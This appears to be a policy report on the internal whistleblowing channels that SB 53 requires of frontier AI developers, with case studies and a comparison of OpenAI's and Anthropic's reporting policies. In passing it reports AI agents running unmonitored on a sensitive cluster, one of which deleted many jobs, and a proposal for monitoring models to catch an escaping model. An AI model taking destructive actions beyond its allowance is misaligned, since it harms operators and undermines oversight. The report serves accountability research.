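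The Boeing case resembles the engineer's report about a skipped safety test. The employee reported through the ordinary route, a manager who had apparently taken no part in the falsification. A missing physical test is easy to confirm, and Boeing had a regulator to tell, which was already watching it closely after the door plug accident. Most of what is known about how the report was passed on comes from Boeing itself, but within weeks a concern from the factory floor had reached people who could order reinspections, and the employee does not seem to have needed the portal.

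### Nuclear power and Millstone

The closest match to the channels SB 53 requires is in nuclear power, where a safety report often concerns a disaster that has not happened and experts may disagree about how likely it is. US nuclear plants generally have an employee concerns programme, an office outside line management that takes reports in confidence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission encourages these programmes but does not require them. It forbids retaliation and also takes reports directly, including through inspectors it stations at the plants. Most technical problems never reach the programme, because staff handle them day to day through the system every plant must have for recording and correcting faults.

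In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, noticed that when the company refuelled one of the three reactors at its Millstone plant in Connecticut, it routinely moved all of the fuel into a storage pool sooner after shutdown than the plant's rules allowed. The pool's cooling system was not designed for that much heat. Galatis told his supervisors, who disputed that there was a problem and took well over a year to report it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). When he went to the NRC himself, he found that its staff had known about the practice for years. He joined an advocacy group in a formal petition to the NRC in August 1995, and Time magazine put the story on its cover the following March. By the end of that month all three reactors were shut down.

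Northeast Utilities had an employee concerns programme throughout. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review group concluded that the company's Millstone nuclear plant had not tolerated dissent for years, so the programme had made little difference. On 24 October 1996 the NRC ordered the company to write a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and preventing retaliation, and to hire an independent organisation, acceptable to the NRC, to oversee the plan.

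The overseer, Little Harbor Consultants, interviewed staff, examined how the company handled concerns and reported publicly to the NRC. The company had to show that employees were willing to raise concerns, that line managers resolved them, and that the programme worked for people who would not go to a manager. After a dispute in 1997 over the dismissal of two contractors who had raised concerns, the plant set up a board to check proposed disciplinary action for signs of retaliation. The first reactor restarted in the summer of 1998 and the NRC lifted the order in 1999, but the reactor in Galatis's complaint never reopened.

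After the change at Millstone, the company could not sell power until an outsider was satisfied with how it treated people who reported problems. No California agency can keep an AI model off the market on those grounds. A developer could still appoint a similar overseer and adopt the check on dismissals, but without a regulator's backing, the overseer's only leverage would be its willingness to resign or go public. A written rule on how long fuel had to cool also helped Galatis by making his claim checkable. The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires large developers to publish could help an AI researcher in the same way if their commitments are as specific.

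### A memo to OpenAI's board

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems much smarter than people. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written an internal memo the year before, warning that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its models or its most important research secrets. He first shared it with colleagues and some of the leadership. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he also sent it to board members.

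By his account, the directors then pressed management about security, management was angry that he had gone to them, and human resources gave him a formal warning. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said the supposed leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had shared with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He also said the company told him that the earlier memo was the reason it fired him instead of warning him again.

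OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. It also disputed his description of its security, including a breach that it said it had dealt with and reported to the board before he joined. Nobody outside the company can determine which account is right. If his is accurate, people with authority received his warning and used it, but he had no protection once management learned that it came from him. SB 53 might not have helped him much, because it is unclear whether the law protects disclosures to outside directors.

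### A safety executive's dismissal

OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child safety concerns, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an opinion article that argues for stronger federal protection. The Wall Street Journal reported that the product was a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised and attributed it to sexual discrimination against a male employee, an allegation she denies.

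Sayidali and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation. An honest disciplinary decision and a pretext would look the same from outside, and the timing fits both. A check like the one Millstone introduced would have helped whichever side is telling the truth, because someone outside her management line would have examined the complaint against her before the company acted on it. SB 53 would probably not have covered her objections, because harm to children from sexual content is not on the act's list of catastrophic risks. She would have had to report a breach of the disclosure rules instead.

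### Eleven months without biological safeguards

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed a failure that no employee is known to have reported. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop the company's models from helping anyone make a biological weapon did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test those models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the log of what they would have caught.

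Anthropic later had one of its models search the transcripts for dangerous biological content. The model flagged 1,197, and staff read the 62 that did not come from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests of the safeguards. They found no clearly concerning misuse. The company said the discovery made it think other such gaps were more likely.

There is no public evidence that a staff report played any part in the discovery. The Next Web and two detailed commentaries explain the cause and the scale but do not identify who noticed. The commentaries are rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), by a security blogger, and thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), from the newsletter of the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. An employee may have raised it, an engineer may have come across the setting during other work, or it may have come up while Anthropic was dealing with an outside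 tip that arrived the same month. The tip was about a few contractors who had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to reach models they were not supposed to use. Anthropic contained that breach within 90 minutes of learning about it.

Internal reporting had little to do with how other recent failures at Anthropic came to light. rud.is describes AI agents running without monitoring on a sensitive computing cluster, which staff discovered because one deleted a large number of jobs. In another case, incidents during model evaluations went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing the transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman.

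Employees can report only what they notice, and most would see no sign that a fault had stopped monitoring software from working. Contractors were probably best placed to spot the missing filters, since some may have found a model answering questions it would normally refuse, but SB 53 gives them no right to use the channel. A covered employee who knew about the setting could have reported it as a danger from January 2026. In February, Anthropic published a risk report that rated the risk from its models as very low without considering the contractor platforms, so an employee could then have challenged that report too. The company has since revised the rating to low.

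### How reports get lost

These organisations usually lost a report because somebody relabelled it, which sent it to people who could not fix the original problem.

Companies that relabel a concern most often treat it as a personnel matter. Wells Fargo turned a question about sales goals into thousands of disciplinary cases. According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI responded to a memo about security with a warning from human resources. The personnel issue may be real, since a person who raises a valid concern can also have broken a rule. But the company may settle that issue and close the file without resolving the concern. A developer should therefore keep the safety question in a separate case with its own investigator, and keep that case open even if the reporter leaves.

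Managers may also treat a report as an objection to a decision they have already made. Wells Fargo's branch leadership accepted poor-quality accounts as a consequence of running a sales business. When its own project team recommended in 2012 that it stop raising sales goals, the leadership responded mainly with more training and monitoring. At an AI company, the equivalent reply is that the leadership knew about the risk and chose to launch. That is sometimes a fair answer, because a reporting channel is not meant to reopen every release decision. Its fairness depends on what the decision-makers knew, so an investigator should get the record of the decision and check whether it contains the fact in the report. If it doesn't, they decided without considering that fact. If the launch broke the company's published framework, it was not purely a business decision.

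Reports also fail when they go to the people they are about. Galatis's supervisors had their own practice to defend. Human resources staff in Wells Fargo's branch business answered to the head of that business, and the directors found that she and her risk officer had kept the number of dismissals from the board. Even an honest manager who believes the practice is safe will read the report as a misunderstanding and reply accordingly. SB 53 keeps accused executives out of the quarterly briefing, but that would have come too late for these reports, which were mishandled earlier by a supervisor or business unit with every reason to think well of their own work.

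### Why published cases are mostly failures

Most of these cases became public through a lawsuit, a journalist, a regulator or an angry former employee. Successful internal reports seldom become public in any of these ways, so most are missing here, as they were from Dyck and colleagues' list of frauds. The 787 case is an exception largely because Boeing had to deal with the FAA.

Suppose a company receives 100 serious reports, fixes 90 of the problems and ignores 10. If half of the ignored reports eventually reach the press and only one of the successes does, the public sees five failures and one success. The channel succeeds nine times out of ten, but readers would conclude that it fails five times out of six. Public cases can also make a channel look better than it is, because ignored warnings about things that never go wrong stay hidden too, and for rare catastrophes those could be nearly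 all of the ignored warnings.

The cases therefore help explain how reports get lost, but they are almost no help in estimating how often this happens. The Attorney General's annual report will not include those figures, but developers could publish some of them. Anthropic already publishes accounts of its own failures. If each account included who noticed the problem and whether anyone had raised it before, outsiders could begin to tell whether the company's channel was catching any problems.

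## Checking whether a developer's channel meets the law

SB 53 does not require a developer to publish anything about its channel, so outsiders can only check the policies a company chooses to publish against the duties in section 1107.1 of the Labor Code. Employees and directors can test the channel itself. Among the large American developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published whistleblowing policies, and Anthropic has published just one of its two.

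### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI opened its Integrity Line in April 2024, before the Legislature passed SB 53 (OpenAI, 2026). It revised its Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still scored that version in July. The line takes oral and written reports from everyone who works for the company, including interns and contractors. OpenAI promises that it cannot access metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter, a protection SB 53 does not require. The policy also cites SB 53 by its full title, lists the California Attorney General's hotline as an outside route, and says that staff need not warn the company before using it.

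OpenAI falls short in how it follows up on reports, because it handles "misconduct" and "AI safety concerns" differently. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest, assigns an investigator and promises an update within 30 days "absent extenuating circumstances". For a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and tells the reporter when the review has ended. The policy sets no deadline for this and says the review is "not considered a formal investigation".

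An engineer's report about a skipped safety test could count as either a safety concern or misconduct under OpenAI's definitions. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, as an example of a safety concern, but it treats an intentional violation of its policies on safe development or testing as misconduct. The category therefore depends on whether somebody skipped the test on purpose. The engineer probably doesn't know that, and finding out would normally take an investigation.

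SB 53 does not distinguish between reports of misconduct and safety concerns. The monthly update must cover the actions a company has taken in response, such as consulting experts, as well as the status of its investigation. This weakens any argument that a company without a formal investigation has no status to report. A court must read the act liberally, so it would probably treat the review as the investigation, and OpenAI would then owe monthly updates on both kinds of report. If a case stayed open for five months, OpenAI's policy would provide for one update on a misconduct report and none on a safety concern until the case closed.

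The safety review also has a narrower purpose than the act. OpenAI wants to find out whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and it may conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision that involved the appropriate people. That is a fair answer to an employee who disagrees with a launch, but it doesn't address an allegation that the launch broke the law.

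OpenAI's policy defines "good faith" as a reasonable belief, which is closer to SB 53's test for protection from retaliation than to its looser test for using the channel. The policy makes up for this because it also invites people to report possible misconduct when they are unsure. It also protects people who raise any AI safety concern, however small the possible harm.

### Anthropic's policies

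Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It commits the company to accepting anonymous or named reports that the company has broken the policy. Staff must have a choice of recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. This improves on the December 2025 arrangement, under which reports about the officer went to the company's president.

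Anthropic also promises to update the board quarterly on these reports, substantiated or not, and to notify it promptly of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. A separate policy sets out the procedure in more detail. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that its February 2026 revision added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The institute scored a version dated 24 March.

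According to AIWI, Anthropic was the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its reporting system. The company had not explained what it would measure or how. Sending regular test reports through the hotline would be a good start, since Soltes found obstacles at about a fifth of the companies whose hotlines he tested.

The main gap is in what the published channel covers. The Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and a footnote leaves SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk to separate compliance documents. Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, is the document that meets SB 53. An employee could find that the company broke that framework, or misled the state about its internal use of models, without finding a breach of the scaling policy.

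Anthropic has an unpublished internal whistleblowing policy for violations of law, which presumably covers SB 53 concerns. Its public summary describes the anonymous channel as "specifically for reporting potential violations" of its commitments under the scaling policy. If the internal guidance uses similar wording, an employee with an SB 53 concern might think they had no anonymous way to report it. Anthropic could remove that doubt by adding one sentence that names SB 53.

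### The duties and the promises

| SB 53 duty | OpenAI, policy of 12 January 2026 | Anthropic, published documents to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept anonymous reports from covered employees | Yes, from all personnel | Yes, about breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Accept reports of danger from a catastrophic risk | Yes, as safety concerns | Clearly so only if the danger involves a breach of that policy |
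| Accept reports of SB 53 violations | Yes | Presumably, under the unpublished policy |
| Update the reporter monthly | One update within 30 days for misconduct; a closing message for safety concerns | No promise found by the Future of Life Institute, even of feedback within three months |
| Share reports and responses with officers and directors quarterly | No; board committees may hear of serious cases | Quarterly updates to the board; officers not mentioned |
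| Need not brief an accused officer or director | Conflict check on misconduct cases; nothing about briefings | A board member receives reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer; nothing about briefings |
| Tell covered employees their rights | Explains outside reporting; no mention of posters or a yearly notice | Not covered in the scaling policy |
| Leave staff free to go to the authorities | Yes, without telling OpenAI first | Full marks from the Future of Life Institute for explaining this right |

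AIWI, which had criticised OpenAI's 2024 policy, made a similar comparison for the company's new policy in January 2026. It found that the new policy fully or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical, and called the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company. It also listed four SB 53 commitments that the policy lacked: monthly updates, quarterly reporting to officers and directors, a yearly notice of rights, and a separate process for reports about senior leaders.

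The first two are real omissions, but the other two criticisms are weaker. A developer can give notice with a poster instead of a yearly message, and the act allows the company not to brief an accused executive but doesn't forbid the briefing. AIWI also inferred that OpenAI considers all its employees "covered", since the policy lets anyone use the line. But OpenAI may have opened the channel to everyone, which gives staff access without SB 53's protection.

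### The ratings of Google, Meta and xAI

The Future of Life Institute scored whistleblowing policies on 29 items, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The averages, out of 10, were 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google, 5.4 for OpenAI, 4.7 for Meta and 1.0 for xAI.

The scores depend heavily on what companies told the institute. Google has published no full policy, yet it scored slightly above OpenAI and just below Anthropic because the institute also counted Google's survey answers. xAI did not return the 2026 survey, so the institute used its answers from the previous winter. Items with no information scored zero, so xAI's score of 1.0 partly reflects how little it has disclosed.

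At least one score looks wrong. OpenAI got zero for two-way anonymous reporting, although its policy states that the company can communicate with anonymous reporters through the Integrity Line. The overall score appears to be the average of five category averages. If so, full marks on that item would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6, almost level with Anthropic's. The differences between the top three companies are therefore too small for an employee to judge from them which channel is safest.

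Meta told the institute that it was still developing a procedure for reporting breaches of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework and dangers from catastrophic risk. The wording closely follows SB 53, which had been in force for five months when the institute stopped collecting evidence. If Meta had already crossed the compute threshold, its older hotline would have had to meet the law's requirements in the meantime. Reports under the new procedure would go to an internal governance function, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. Meta would still have to brief its board of directors each quarter.

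### Promises and practice

A developer may meet a requirement that its policy doesn't mention. SB 53 applies whether or not a company's policy repeats it, and OpenAI's compliance team may send monthly updates without having promised them. AIWI made the same point about all four of its criticisms. The omission still does some harm, because employees who don't know about the monthly updates won't notice if one doesn't arrive.

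A developer may also fail to keep its promises. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's whistleblowing scores reasonable but thought its conduct undermined them, because Meta had enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. AIWI points out that even an excellent policy can fail because of informal retaliation or poorly resourced investigations.

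An employee can learn more by asking. Before reporting anything, they can use the anonymous line to ask whether the company will send monthly updates and who will read the report. The reply will show whether anyone is answering, and the question reveals nothing about the employee's work. Directors, or an auditor working for them, can check more:

- Send a harmless test report from a personal device and record how long the acknowledgement and the first update take.
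- List the date of every report since January 2026 and check whether the company sent an update for each month that the case was open.
- Compare the intake log with what two outside directors remember receiving.
- Ask a sample of security engineers and model testers where the channel is and whether they may go straight to the Attorney General.

The auditor should work from copies without names or report keys, and the few people who answer reports should not know when a test is coming.

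### What "reasonable" might mean

No court appears to have interpreted the act's undefined phrase "reasonable internal process", but the rest of the subdivision gives some guidance. The company must update an anonymous reporter every month, so the process must include a way to reply to that person. A suggestion box would fail, as would a web form that doesn't let the reporter return to check for updates. A phone line that showed the company a caller's number would not be anonymous.

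Courts often judge reasonableness partly by what similar companies do. OpenAI and Anthropic offer two-way anonymous channels at a cost that is tiny compared with $500 million in revenue, so another large developer would struggle to argue that it could not offer one. Industry practice is less helpful on the harder questions. For example, no published policy from a large developer puts independent directors in charge of all reports, so a court could hardly call a process unreasonable merely because compliance staff run it.

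### Who can enforce the duty

SB 53's $1 million civil penalty does not cover failing to run a channel, but the Attorney General might still be able to seek penalties of up to $2,500 for each unlawful business practice under California's unfair competition law. That amount is trivial for a large developer unless a court counts many violations.

Covered employees can probably sue under section 1107.1. A court could order the company to open a channel or resume its updates, but an employee who has not suffered retaliation would find it hard to show financial loss. Without the section's provision for attorney's fees, few lawyers would take a case that was unlikely to produce damages.

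Another California law, the Private Attorneys General Act, allows an employee who has personally suffered a Labor Code violation to seek civil penalties on the state's behalf. Where the code sets no penalty, the usual amount is $100 for each affected employee in each pay period. Suppose a developer with 300 covered employees, paid every two weeks, ran no channel for a year. If a court decided that the failure affected all 300, the penalty could reach $780,000 (300 × 26 × $100), most of which would go to the state. If the developer had a channel but stopped updating one reporter, the penalty would be about $100 every two weeks.

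To sue, an employee has to give their name. The law also does not allow suits over posting and notice requirements, and a company might argue that a monthly update is only a notice, though nobody appears to have tested this argument. A lawsuit is therefore a stronger threat to a company with no channel than to one that neglects individual reporters, although neglect is probably more common.

### Whether a published framework brings the channel under the penalty

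If a large developer describes its channel in its safety framework and then fails to run it, the developer should still be liable for the $1 million penalty for breaching the framework. The practical effect depends on what companies have written in their frameworks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with SB 53, does not mention the Integrity Line or any other whistleblowing channel. The closest reference is "employee escalation", which it lists as one way to detect a possible safety incident. OpenAI promises to triage and investigate such incidents under its response plan. If an employee reported a possible incident through the Integrity Line and nobody looked into it, the Attorney General could argue that OpenAI had broken its framework. Missing a monthly update on that report would not break the framework.

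Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes its reporting process and the quarterly board updates, but its SB 53 framework is a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Breaking those promises would lead to the penalty only if that framework also contained them. A company that publicly described a channel it did not run might violate the act's ban on misleading statements, but the Attorney General would have to show that the statement was about catastrophic risk or the company's compliance with its framework.

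An early dispute over OpenAI's framework shows how much the wording matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misinterpreted the framework but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. A framework that merely promised "ways for staff to raise concerns" would be just as easy to defend. A promise of monthly updates would leave much less room for dispute, because it would be clear whether the company had sent them.

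Companies have a reason to leave the channel out of the framework, because describing it fully exposes them to extra liability. The framework must describe the governance practices that ensure the company follows it, but the act does not list which practices count. Lawmakers could solve the problem by adding the channel to the conduct that the penalty covers.

### What outsiders will see

The Attorney General's yearly report, due from 1 January 2027, will leave out everything that stayed inside a company's channel. Because it will be anonymised, readers may also be unable to tell which developer a whistleblower's report was about.

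The total will be hard to interpret. Many reports could mean that employees know their rights, or that they don't trust their employers' channels. A total of zero could mean that companies are fixing problems themselves, or that employees are afraid to report or doubt that the state would act. The AI company staff who answered AIWI's 2025 survey also doubted that the state would act, so early totals may be small regardless of what is happening inside the companies.

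Companies could publish figures on the use of their own channels. The Future of Life Institute points to Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens, which release whistleblowing statistics every year, and AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published some. None of the AI developers does so regularly, although Anthropic has informally shared some information about use of its channel in a review with METR. The most useful figures would be the number of reports, the share made anonymously, their outcomes, the number of monthly updates due and sent, and the number of retaliation complaints. If a developer received only two or three serious reports, describing their subjects might endanger the people who made them, so it could publish only counts or combine several years.

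### What a silent year means

Even a channel that works perfectly can normally go a year without receiving a serious safety report. If a working channel receives one such report a year on average, and reports arrive independently of each other, the probability of receiving none in a given year is e^−1, or about 37%. The probability of receiving none for two years in a row is about 14%, and for three years about 5%.

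A year without serious reports is still weak evidence that something is wrong with the channel. Suppose an outsider thinks the channel is equally likely to be working or broken, and that a broken channel would get a serious report only once in ten years. A broken channel would get no serious reports in 90% of years, compared with 37% for a working one. After one year without a serious report, the chance that the channel is broken rises from 50% to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.37), or about 71%. For an outsider who started at 10%, it would rise to about 21%.

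A lack of reports is much more informative if the channel also accepts ordinary complaints. The table estimates how many reports a developer with 4,000 staff might expect, based on NAVEX's median of 1.65 reports per 100 employees and its rate for product quality and safety.

| What the company counts | Reports expected in a year | Chance of a year with none |
|---|---|---|
| Product safety reports from 4,000 staff | About 0.5 | About 61% |
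| Serious safety reports, on the assumption above | 1 | 37% |
| Reports of any kind from 300 covered employees | About 5 | Under 1% |
| Reports of any kind from all 4,000 staff | About 66 | Practically zero |

A developer that lets all its staff use one channel for every kind of report can therefore learn within months whether people can find it and are willing to use it. A channel that accepts only reports of catastrophic risk from a few hundred people could be broken for years without anyone noticing, unless somebody sends it test reports. The formula probably underestimates how often a year passes with no reports, since one bad incident can prompt several at once and leave other years with none.

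### Illinois and New York

Illinois copied California's channel in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal process, send monthly updates to the reporter and brief officers and directors each quarter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mistakenly presents these duties as going beyond California's approach, but SB 53 has imposed all three since January 2026. New York's law on frontier developers, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower provisions.

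Law firms disagree about when the Illinois channel must open. Morrison Foerster says the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, while Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists the whistleblower duties under 1 January 2028. A developer that already has a channel for its California staff can avoid the question by opening it to staff in Illinois now. It will need to add the Illinois Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline to its notice to employees. Like California, Illinois lets companies either display the notice or send it yearly for employees to acknowledge, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*.

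The Illinois law goes further on audits. Each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The law sets rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest. The company must publish a redacted summary and send the full report to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

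It is uncertain whether Illinois's auditors will examine the channel. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the audits as covering the developer's compliance, while Shumaker describes them as covering compliance with the developer's safety framework. On Shumaker's narrower description, an auditor would have no duty to test the channel unless the developer had written it into the framework. Like California's law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires the framework to cover "internal governance practices" that ensure the developer carries it out. Leaving the channel out of the framework could therefore put it outside both Illinois's audits and California's penalty. A developer that wants to know whether its channel works can ask the auditor to include it anyway.

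### Proposed changes and federal law

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after its own cybersecurity incidents, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, described as proof of how capable AI has become at hacking. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Calls For California To Strengthen Its AI Safety Laws*, quoted a proposal about monitoring models during training and evaluation. It would have helped companies catch an escaping model sooner, but it did not address the reporting channel.

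If California required independent safety assessments, an assessor could check a developer's reporting channel, but only if lawmakers included the channel in the assessor's remit. OpenAI supports California bills that would create a framework for these assessments and set standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. The company opposed Wiener's vetoed 2024 bill and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It has since backed the laws in New York and Illinois.

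OpenAI also wants Congress to pass mandatory national rules, and calls its support for compatible state laws in the meantime "reverse federalism". A federal statute could override SB 53 if the two conflicted or if Congress chose to replace state rules. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order alone cannot override SB 53, which remains in force.

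A federal statute could end the channel duty, depending on its wording. A law that replaced state rules on testing and releasing models might not affect the Labor Code, because states have long regulated employment. A law that replaced every state rule on frontier developers could remove the monthly updates and quarterly briefings, and the RAISE Act would not be a substitute. Listed developers would still need audit committee hotlines, but only for accounting and auditing concerns. Employees with a safety concern would then depend on their employer's policy and any protection in the new law.
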